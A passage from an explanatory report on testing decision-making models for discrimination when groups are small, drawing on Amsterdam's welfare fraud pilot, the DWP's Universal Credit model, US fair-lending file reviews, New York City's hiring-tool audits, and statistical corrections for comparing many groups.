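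An operator can make a model worse by reacting to a noisy result, and even a justified correction can have side effects. Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out sex, nationality and age.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. City staff re-examined the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city compared the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. This share was 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for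 those with a Western one.

The City of Amsterdam then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. In the Dutch algorithm register, the city listed its bias analysis among the pilot's advantages.

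From June to August 2023 the city used the model on live applications, nearly 1,600 of them over the pilot, and the pattern reversed.

| Who chose the cases | More often flagged wrongly, by nationality | More often flagged wrongly, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

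In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the model wrongly flagged people. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. The women's rate would be 12.2%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the women's rate would be 36.6%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in only about one pilot in 200.

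Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversal. The test applications were older than the live ones, and the training data were very different from both. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

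The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It did so partly because of bias, but also because the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right people to flag. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and refine it.

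Supporters of an exemption could point out that the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. An alarm about a model is a reason to compare it with its replacement, which may be worse. But if the city had exempted the pilot because it was small, its latest evidence would have been the reassuring result on old applications. The argument still gives operators a reason not to change a model because of one weak result. They can follow that advice and still run the test, as long as they look more closely at a flag before acting on it.

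### Testing requires sensitive data

To compare groups, an operator has to know who belongs to them, and many people would rather not tell an employer or a benefits office their religion or sexual orientation. The privacy problem is worse when numbers are small. If only one person of a certain religion applied this year, a published table of results by religion would reveal that person's result.

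Operators can reduce the privacy risk and still allow the test. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals. This took a lot of time and required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, outsiders could examine how the model treated eight demographic groupings without seeing anyone's file.

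Without such data, an operator may report that it found no problem when it did not look. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department's internal analysis from February 2024, described in Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but the department still had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", on the grounds that its safeguards, such as a human decision in every case, protected everyone.

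The department kept the results private because it thought publishing them would help fraudsters. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes that the department nevertheless said in its annual report that the results raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then agreed to publish its analysis, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

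The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers a year in which the department paid 1.4 million advances. It measured only one legally protected characteristic, age. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others, and the department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of them answer. Among claimants whom the model flagged as high-risk, fewer than 70% did. The overall conclusion was "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

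The 70% rule is sensible because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But incomplete answers can still limit the range of a group's possible share. Suppose 60% of flagged claimants answered, and half of these said they belonged to a certain ethnic group. That group would then make up between 30% and 70% of all flagged claimants. If it made up only 10% of all claimants, even 30% would be worrying.

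Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a harsher criticism from Amnesty International's evidence to the committee. Amnesty argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse. A fairer summary of the department's findings would have listed race, sex and religion as "not tested", separately from any conclusion about age.

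Checking a model's inputs is another way to get reassurance without comparing groups. In August 2026 the IMA, a UK watchdog for the rights of European citizens, closed an inquiry into the same model. The IMA said in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the department had convinced it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that other safeguards were effective. Yet the department's figures show that the model referred non-UK nationals for review 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Caseworkers refused about the same share of the referred requests in both groups, so by Amsterdam's measure non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be referred wrongly. The figures cover all non-UK nationals, while the IMA is responsible only for some European citizens, so its conclusion could still be right for them, but knowing that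 the model does not use nationality isn't enough to establish that.

Privacy concerns are therefore still a reason to collect less data, keep it secure and publish it carefully, but they don't justify reporting a characteristic as checked when the operator never measured it.

### The smallest groups can have the largest disparities

The largest disparity in the DWP's figures was in the smallest age group. The model referred claimants aged 66 or older 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and these referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. The group made up 0.1% of the cases, and the department advises treating the group's results with caution because the sample is small.

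That caution makes sense for the exact ratio of 49, but the disparity was statistically significant. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the model profiled around a million people in a year, and 0.1% of a million is 1,000 people. The model can't have referred more than 100% of the older group, so a ratio of 49 means it referred at most about 2% of those aged 35 to 44. With a rate that low, even a few dozen older claimants could provide strong evidence of a disparity.

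The department says the older claimants are unusual because they qualify only through a partner or by moving from an earlier benefit. This may well be why the model fails for them. A model learns less about people who rarely appear in its training data, and a fraud model may score unusual circumstances as signs of fraud. A rule that exempted groups below 1% of cases would have removed the clearest warning in the analysis.

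Such a rule would remove many groups. In the diabetes records that Herlihy and colleagues used, 8 of the 32 groups formed by sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten patients, and almost half had fewer than 25. They also point to a well-known study in which commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs made far more errors for darker-skinned women than for other groups. A size threshold could hide a failure like that. Small groups also produce extreme results by chance, so a striking figure needs checking before anyone acts on it.

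### Small operators pay more per case

A $4,000 review costs our employer $20 per applicant, while an employer with 20,000 applicants would pay 20 cents. That difference is real, but it is mainly an argument about who should do the review. If the 50 employers that use the same model split the cost of one review, each would pay $80, or 40 cents per applicant. The provider could also do the review once and include the cost in its price. Each employer would then need to check only how it uses the model.

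Some checks take less work for a small operator. The employer in our example can read all 30 applications from group B, and similar ones from group A, in a day. A company with 3,000 applicants from group B would have to read only a sample.

An exemption is easiest to defend for an operator that built its own model and uses it on 40 people a year for something minor, such as choosing which customers get a discount. It has nobody to share the cost of testing with, and no plausible test result would justify an expensive review. Even this operator can keep a record of its decisions and write "not tested" in any account it gives of the model's fairness, since both cost almost nothing.

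## What do rules and supervisors ask for when numbers are small?

Under US rules, a small number of cases is seldom a reason to stop looking for discrimination. When there are too few cases for statistics, bank examiners read individual files instead. New York City lets auditors of hiring tools use other employers' records or test data. Under the 1978 federal employment guidelines, employers should keep collecting records until they have enough. Since 2025, federal agencies have been abandoning one of the two main legal theories behind these rules.

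### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It doesn't require prejudice or a conscious intention to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a policy applied to everyone burdens one group more than others, and the organisation either can't justify the policy or could have met the same need in a less harmful way.

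Either disparate treatment or disparate impact could explain the employer's 15-point gap. Marking down CVs that signal membership of group B would be disparate treatment, while rewarding experience that fewer group B applicants have could be disparate impact. An examiner who compares individual files is looking mainly for disparate treatment.

### When bank examiners use statistics and when they read files

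*Fair Lending* (2023) is a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. It adapts procedures that several federal banking agencies adopted together in 2009. An examiner first picks a product, a decision and two groups to compare, such as refusals of home loans to Black and White applicants over the past 12 months. The examiner then counts the refusals in the protected group and the approvals in the comparison, or "control," group.

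| Files available | Number of files | Files to review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, protected group | 5 to 50 | All |
| | 51 to 150 | 51 to 100 |
| | More than 150 | 75 to 150 |
| Approvals, control group | 20 to 50 | 20 to 50 |
| | 51 to 250 | 51 to 125 |
| | More than 250 | 100 to 300 |

Examiners also normally review no more than five times as many approvals as refusals. Within each range, they read more files when the bank's own controls are weak. For interest rates and other loan terms, they compare approved borrowers from both groups, again with minimums of five and 20.

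If the numbers are well above these maximums, the OCC's economists usually build a statistical model of the bank's decisions. A model can account for many differences between applicants at once, while a file review is better at finding specific instances of unequal treatment. Examiners may read some files to check the model for data errors or missing factors, but the OCC warns them not to dismiss a statistical result simply because of what a file review found.

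Examiners generally should not choose a comparison that falls below the minimums of five refusals and 20 approvals. These minimums are low. Our employer isn't a bank, but if it were examined like one, this year's 17 refusals in group B and 102 invitations in group A would be more than enough. Following the table, an examiner would read all 17 refusals and between 51 and 85 of the invitations. Even an employer with 60 applicants a year and the same mix would average about five refusals in group B and 31 invitations in group A, just enough for a review. A significance test on those 60 applicants would detect the 15-point gap only about 13% of the time.

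Small banks can also use the table to plan their own checks. *Fair Lending*, an appendix to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's examination manual, has examiners ask whether a bank's self-test covers at least as many transactions as they would review themselves. If a bank creates new data to test its compliance, US law treats the results as privileged, which protects them from disclosure unless the bank chooses to share them. Rerunning a model on altered applications would plausibly qualify, but analyzing existing loan files would not.

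### How a comparative file review works

In a comparative file review, reviewers check whether the bank treated similar people from different groups alike, rather than whether each decision was correct. Checking decisions one at a time could miss unequal treatment, because a bank can follow its written criteria when it refuses one applicant and quietly relax them for another.

The examiner first interviews the staff who make the decisions, to learn how they apply the bank's standards in practice. The examiner then narrows the sample to comparable loans and sets aside the obvious cases, meaning refused applicants whom hardly any lender would approve and approved applicants with no significant flaws. The remaining files are the marginal cases, including applicants who narrowly missed or met a requirement and those for whom the bank waived a rule.

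Discrimination is more likely among marginal cases because they leave more room for discretion. A loan officer may help one applicant fix a problem and refuse another with the same problem. In the handbook's example, a lender found a court judgment on a non-minority couple's credit report. It discussed the judgment with them, learned that the court had since cancelled it, and approved their car loan. The lender also found adverse information on a minority couple's report, but refused them without asking about it.

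For each reason for refusal, the examiner ranks the refused applicants from the protected group by how close they came to meeting the requirement. The applicant who came closest becomes the benchmark. The examiner then looks for approved applicants from the control group who were no better qualified than the benchmark on that requirement. The handbook calls these cases overlaps. If there are none, and the bank gave both groups the same help, the examiner has found no sign of disparate treatment in that sample.

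Before comparing applicants, the examiner has to adjust for any help the bank gave them. Suppose a bank approved an applicant whose debts were 42% of their income after it counted their overtime pay. It refused someone from the protected group at 46% without counting their overtime, which would have lowered the figure to 41%. The examiner uses 41% as the benchmark, so the refused applicant is slightly better placed than the approved one.

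When examiners find an overlap, they ask the bank to explain it. The bank may say that the decision was a close call. The OCC accepts this only if the two applicants had different strengths and weaknesses that reasonable underwriters could weigh differently. Examiners should be sceptical if the bank cites a "gut feeling". They should also check whether the bank had the stated reason in mind when it made the decision, since it is easy to find a flaw in a refused application afterwards.

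The bank may also say that its decisions are inconsistent for everyone. This objection matters because a review of a few dozen files has no stated false alarm rate. If a lender tossed a coin to decide each of its marginal cases, ten from group B and 50 from group A, it would refuse about five from group B and approve about 25 from group A. Many of the 25 would be no better qualified than the five, so the examiner would find many overlaps even though the lender was not biased.

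The remedy is to look also for approved applicants from group B who were no better qualified than refused applicants from group A. The coin-tossing lender would produce about as many of these cases as of the first kind. Under the handbook, the bank has to show that similar applicants from the protected group received the favourable treatment about as often. If it can, there is no violation, although the examiner should warn the bank that inconsistent decisions could lead to discrimination in future. With so few files, the two rates will rarely match exactly, so the examiner still has to use judgement.

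### When the numbers are below the minimum

The handbook gives two examples of exceptions to the minimums of five and 20. In one, almost all of 19 male borrowers received low interest rates and almost all of four female borrowers received high ones. In the other, the bank approved almost all of 100 White applicants but refused all four Black applicants.

"Almost all" is vague, but with plausible numbers, both patterns would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the bank approved 95 of the 100 White applicants, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.003% that chance would assign refusals to all four Black applicants. If 18 of the 19 men had low rates and three of the four women had high ones, the probability of a result at least that extreme is about 0.9%. An examiner who screened several hundred fair lenders with numbers like those in the second example would expect to find a few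 such patterns by chance, so the second result is a reason to open the files but not enough to conclude that the lender discriminates.

The OCC tells examiners to treat any clear instance of potential disparate treatment as an apparent violation, whatever the volume of applications, so two files can be enough. Comparing two files reveals almost nothing about how a bank generally treats applicants, but the law also prohibits treating a single applicant worse because of their group. The bank can still explain itself, and examiners should find no violation when an isolated and ambiguous difference is inconsistent with the rest of the bank's conduct.

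Business loan applications differ too much to match closely, so examiners compare each decision with the lender's standards instead of comparing applicants directly. They start with up to ten refusals from the past three months and at least ten similar approvals. If deviations from the standards seem to disadvantage one group, they look at more loans, going back further if necessary.

When a comparison is impossible, examiners can check whether the bank followed rules that apply to every applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits certain practices because they could lead to discrimination. A lender that refuses to consider retirement income breaks the rule even if it has only one applicant. The handbook suggests checking at least ten varied applications for such violations. This can find a likely cause of a difference between groups, though it can't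 show that the difference exists.

If a bank's files don't show applicants' qualifications, or its standards are unclear, the OCC treats the situation as high-risk. Examiners then ask staff how specific approved applicants differed from refused ones, and check whether staff applied the same factors to both groups.

### What a file review can find when a model decides

These procedures assume that people exercise discretion. When a bank uses a credit score, the handbook directs examiners to concentrate on where staff can override it. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and staff approved someone from the control group who scored 600. In the FDIC's comparison, the examiner looks for refused applicants from the protected group who scored 600 or more and checks whether the reason for the exception also applied to them. Examiners make a similar check when staff refused people despite a passing score.

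Our employer could do the same with the cases where its recruiter overrules the model. There may be only a dozen a year, so the employer could read them all.

A file review reveals less about the model itself, because a fixed scoring formula gives identical scores to people with identical inputs. The formula can still rely on an input that closely tracks group membership, so for credit cards, examiners check every variable in the bank's scoring system for direct use of a protected characteristic or a strong correlation with one. They also check the software that feeds the score. In one example from the handbook, a system labels joint applicants as married or unmarried, so they are scored differently.

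A language model that reads whole CVs has no such list of variables. The employer can still compare refused applicants from group B with invited ones from group A, and may find overlaps that no job requirement explains. But it can't interview the model the way an examiner interviews an underwriter, because the reason the model produces may not be what determined its decision.

### What bank examiners no longer check

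In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact and removed the subject from its handbook. Its bulletin, *Fair Lending* (2025), follows an April executive order that directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability. Examiners no longer ask banks for their own analyses of disparate-impact risk. The change applies to small community banks as well as large ones.

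The OCC still assesses banks' fair lending risks, analyses mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment, and conducts examinations. The sample-size tables and the file review remain because they are tools for finding disparate treatment. The change may therefore reduce supervision of small lenders less than supervision of large ones, since a disparate-impact case usually depends on statistics that a small lender's records can't provide. The combined records of a large group of small lenders using the same model could have provided those statistics.

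The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, has made a similar change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the bureau's final rule removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026, but adds that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law. Lenders still have reason to check for disparate impact, because liability for it remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. A mortgage lender whose model disadvantages a group without good reason could therefore still lose a lawsuit, even though its federal examiner no longer asks about disparate impact.

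### New York City's rules for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, or the equivalent for tools that give scores, and divides it by the highest figure for any group to get an impact ratio. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

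An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. The official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), allows test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The phrase is confusing because significance is a property of a result, and an audit of a fair tool should usually find no significant gap however many records it uses. It probably means there must be enough data to detect a gap, but the department has set no standard and leaves the decision to the auditor.

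Our employer's auditor could therefore reasonably say that 30 applicants from group B are too few, or that they are enough. The department also sets no requirements for test data. The auditor must explain in the published summary why they used test data and where it came from, so readers can question those choices. But two auditors could follow the rules and still test the same tool on very different people.

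Employers can also combine their records. An employer may rely on an audit that uses several employers' data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. There is no minimum contribution, and the employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. If 50 employers like ours took part, the audit would cover 8,500 applicants from group A and 1,500 from group B. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about four points, compared with 26 points for one employer's records. But the result would be an average, so the audit could miss problems with engineering jobs if the tool works fairly for sales jobs.

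An employer that doesn't know its applicants' race or sex can use test data, but the city bars the auditor from inferring either from names or other clues. The ban avoids errors from misclassifying people, but it also means that an employer with no demographic records learns nothing about how the tool treated its actual applicants. The published summary must at least give the number of people whose group is unknown. The OCC, by contrast, allows bank examiners to consider proxies for loans where lenders generally may not collect demographic information.

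### The 2% exclusion

Under the city's rule, an auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor still has to justify the exclusion and publish the number of people in the group and their selection rate or scoring rate.

A percentage cutoff is a poor way to identify unreliable results. With 200 applicants, a group of four is exactly 2%, so the auditor has to calculate its ratio. If the highest group's rate is 60%, even a fair tool would produce a ratio below four-fifths for that group about 18% of the time. With 20,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 399, even though that is enough people to detect a 15-point gap almost every time.

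A rule based on the number of people would be better, though any fixed minimum can hide a striking result in a tiny group. The city's rule still requires the group's numbers, so a reader of the summary can at least notice such a result.

### Compliance with the New York law

Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates that an automated tool was used. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

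The city has not found many violations either. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), its auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints, but received only two about automated hiring tools in two years. Candidates may not know that an employer used such a tool, so they are unlikely to complain that its audit is missing.

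Even full compliance would have limited consequences. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains that the law doesn't require an employer to do anything in response to an audit's results. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large disparity may keep using the tool unless another law, such as the ban on discrimination, prevents it. This spares low-volume employers from having to change a tool because of a false alarm, but it also means that nobody has to check whether the alarm was false.

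### What the 1978 guidelines ask small employers to do

The four-fifths rule and its exception for small numbers come from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies that issued the guidelines gave an example in their official questions and answers, published in 1979. An employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and three of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75, which is below four-fifths. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies say that enforcement is generally inappropriate when one different selection would reverse which group has the higher rate, unless the lower rate continues over time.

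This test requires no statistics, but passing it doesn't make a result significant. Our employer would have to swap five invitations this year before group B had the higher rate. This year's gap would still fail a 5% significance test, so the employer could argue that the numbers are too small.

Under the guidelines, an employer that has made too few selections to determine whether a process has an adverse impact should keep collecting records on the separate stages of the process until it has made enough or the job changes substantially. Simpler record-keeping rules apply to employers with fewer than 100 employees. Waiting for enough selections was realistic for a written exam that stayed the same for a decade, but a provider may replace a language model several times in the three years or more that the employer in our example would need.

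The guidelines also have a 2% threshold, but it differs from New York's. Employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year for each racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. A group that makes up 10% of local workers but only 1% of applicants would still meet the threshold, and its low share of applicants might itself be worth investigating.

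### Whether the guidelines still apply

In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) answers a request from the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. It mainly argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, so the government would be pressuring them to do something that the Constitution forbids it to do itself.

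The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way of uncovering practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It treats common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the work. A person who challenges a practice must show that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. On this reading, our employer would face little legal risk if its model rewards experience, but would still have a problem if the model marks people down for belonging to group B.

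The statute's wording supports the opinion's critics. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and under that text an employer can be liable without proof of intent if a practice causes a disparity the employer cannot justify. The Supreme Court had also held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971 that good intentions do not excuse a test that creates a barrier unrelated to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that later Supreme Court decisions require a narrower reading. Its opinions guide federal agencies, but courts can disagree, and workers can still bring their own cases.

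One of the opinion's objections is that the guidelines lead almost all employers to analyse race. An employer must validate a selection procedure, meaning show that it measures or predicts success in the job, only if the procedure has an adverse impact, and the opinion points out that employers often can't know this until they have done a study. This objection is especially relevant to small employers, because an employer with few cases may do the study and still not know. The opinion also accepts that statistics can be one piece of evidence for intentional discrimination, so records of how a model treated each group still have legal value.

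The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. Law360 reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its own hiring guidelines to the White House for review. The law firm NT Lakis advises private employers that they don't need to change how they review their procedures yet, because the EEOC's version remains valid, but that they should prepare for its withdrawal. Until the EEOC issues a final rescission, the provisions on small numbers continue to apply to private employers.

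## What goes wrong when many small groups are compared at once?

New York's auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. This works well with a few large groups. With many small ones, chance has usually raised the highest rate and lowered the lowest, so the comparison exaggerates real disparities and can show a large one where none exists.

### Ten groups of 20 people

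Suppose the employer's 200 applicants fell into ten groups of 20, such as five age bands for each sex, and the model had a 60% chance of inviting each applicant, whatever their group. Chance alone would typically move a group's observed rate by about 11 points. In an average year, the highest group rate would be 76% and the lowest 43%, a gap of 33 points. In more than 99% of years, at least one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the highest.

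The gap grows as the employer divides the same 200 people into more groups, because each group's rate becomes noisier and there are more chances for an extreme result.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average gap between highest and lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6 points |
| 5 | 40 | 18 points |
| 10 | 20 | 33 points |
| 20 | 10 | 56 points |

A model can therefore seem less fair by nationality than by sex simply because there are more nationalities.

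Other summaries have the same flaw. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six of them, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, the ratio of the two, and the variance of the rates. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences on average. If the true rates are equal, the true spread is zero, so noise can only increase the observed spread.

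### Subtracting the noise

For the variance, the size of the exaggeration follows a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Each of the ten groups has a sampling variance, r(1 − r)/m, of 0.60 × 0.40 / 20 = 0.012. The employer should therefore expect an observed variance of 0.012 even though the true variance is zero.

The correction is to estimate the average sampling variance from the data and subtract it, reporting zero if the result is negative. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers have long used it to judge how much the results of separate studies differ.

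Suppose the ten groups receive 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 16 invitations this year. Their rates run from 45% to 80%, a gap of 35 points. The observed variance of 0.0111 is below the estimated sampling variance of 0.0115, so the corrected estimate is zero and chance is enough to explain the whole spread.

The correction removes too little noise when groups are very small. The formula r(1 − r)/m, where r is a group's observed rate and m is its size, underestimates the sampling variance by 5% on average for a group of 20 and by half for a group of two. For a single person the estimate is always zero, because the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. Dividing by m − 1 instead of m removes this bias for groups of two or more.

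The corrected variance measures how much the groups really differ, which determines how far to shrink a small group's estimate, but it does not identify which group the model treats badly.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

The employer also needs a range of plausible values for the variance. A common way to get one is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 20 people at random from each group's applicants, allowing repeats, and recalculates the variance. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range.

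The ordinary correction fails on bootstrap samples because the observed rates already contain one round of sampling noise and the bootstrap adds another. Lum and colleagues show that the sampling variance of a resampled rate is 2r(1 − r)/m − r(1 − r)/m². For the ten groups this is 0.0234, almost double the original 0.012. The ordinary correction subtracts only one round, so about 0.012 remains and the fair model again appears to treat groups differently. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts both rounds from every resampled variance.

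They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True rates | People in each group | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

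When the model treated everyone alike, the intervals from the first two methods never included the true value. The double-corrected intervals included it more often than necessary, which makes them a conservative test for disparity.

### A disparity that disappeared

Lum and colleagues then trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They tested it on about 14,650 people, of whom 86% were White and 0.9% were in the American Indian and Eskimo category. The oldest of eight age groups had about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the group's true positive rate.

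Without correction, the intervals suggested that true positive rates clearly differed between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. This does not show that the model was fair, because the variance gives a group of 15 the same weight as a group of 12,000, so noise from the smallest groups can obscure a gap between two large ones. An auditor worried about two particular groups should also compare them directly.

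Training a model to remove gaps between groups can ruin its predictions when the gaps are mostly noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes an experiment on German credit records with 32 groups of about 16 people, in which almost no disparity was statistically significant. When the training method penalised every observed gap heavily, the model's prediction error rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everybody a 50% chance. When the method barely penalised gaps that noise could explain, the error stayed near 0.53. But such a method also leaves a real disparity uncorrected if the group is too small to distinguish it from noise.

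### The cost of testing every group

An employer who skips the summaries and tests the ten groups against each other has 45 pairs to compare. Even with a fair model, at least one pair would look significant in about 58% of years. In this year's results, the difference between the highest and lowest rates looks significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but the employer chose that pair after seeing the data. A single test of whether all ten rates are equal gives a p-value of 0.50 for the same results.

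The more groups an audit compares, the more of them are likely to appear unequally treated by chance. This is called the multiple-comparisons problem. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups that a European audit might have to consider, based on nine ethnic backgrounds, 12 nationalities and four other attributes, not including age. If every group were large enough to test, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 130 of them by chance, even if the model treated them all equally.

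The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests each one uses 0.5% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it reduces the power to detect real disparities. If the model invites one of the ten groups at a true rate of 45% and the others at 60%, a test of that group against everyone else detects the disparity 25% of the time at the 5% level, but only 6% of the time at the corrected level.

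Reaching 80% power with ten corrected tests takes about 70% more cases than with one uncorrected test. With 2,592 corrected tests, it takes about 3.3 times as many cases as with one uncorrected test. The number of cases needed therefore grows much more slowly than the number of tests. The bigger problem with adding groups is that each one contains fewer people.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the average share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), the auditor sorts the groups' probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of groups, the second with twice that, and so on. The auditor then flags the last group that meets its limit and every group before it.

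Suppose the five smallest probabilities among ten groups are 0.1%, 0.8%, 1.3%, 1.9% and 4%, and the rest are above 10%. The limits for these five are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, so the procedure flags the first four groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first. If a flag only leads to someone rereading applications, the looser procedure is probably the better choice.

Tang and colleagues prove that the procedure controls false flags when groups don't overlap and the auditor knows in advance the rate to compare each group with. But an employer usually estimates that rate from the same applicants, and groups such as "women" and "women over 60" overlap. Bonferroni's guarantee holds even for overlapping groups. An employer can avoid the correction by naming a single comparison before looking at the data.

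### Searching for the worst-treated group

Some audits search the data for groups that a model serves badly, rather than checking a preset list of groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applied such a search to a model that detects enlarged hearts and found larger gaps than the standard groups showed. Across the 15 groups it discovered, the share of true cases that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98%. In one group, the model detected 98% of true cases but correctly ruled out the condition in only 2% of the patients without it.

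Searching across many groups can find serious failures that nobody thought to look for, but it also favours the groups with the most extreme results. An auditor should therefore measure any gap again on cases that the search did not use. Debelak builds this into one of the FairTree tests, which covers characteristics with several unordered categories, such as occupation. It uses half the cases to rank the categories by the model's errors and the other half to test for a difference. An employer with 200 applicants would have only 100 left for the test.

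### Dropping small groups

Leaving out small groups, as New York's 2% exclusion allows, reduces the noise. But if an auditor required at least 30 people per group, the employer with ten groups of 20 would have nothing left to compare. Each attribute an auditor adds splits applicants into smaller groups, so a minimum size excludes more of them, and minorities are the most likely to be excluded first.

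Dropping small groups also makes a model look fairer because it removes the most variable rates, whether noise or real mistreatment made them extreme. An auditor can instead leave a small group out of the headline gap but still publish its numbers and confidence interval.

### Merging groups into "other"

Merging small groups helps when the model treats them alike. If its true invitation rate is 45% for two groups of 20 applicants and 60% for the other 160, testing the two groups together raises the power from 25% to 40%.

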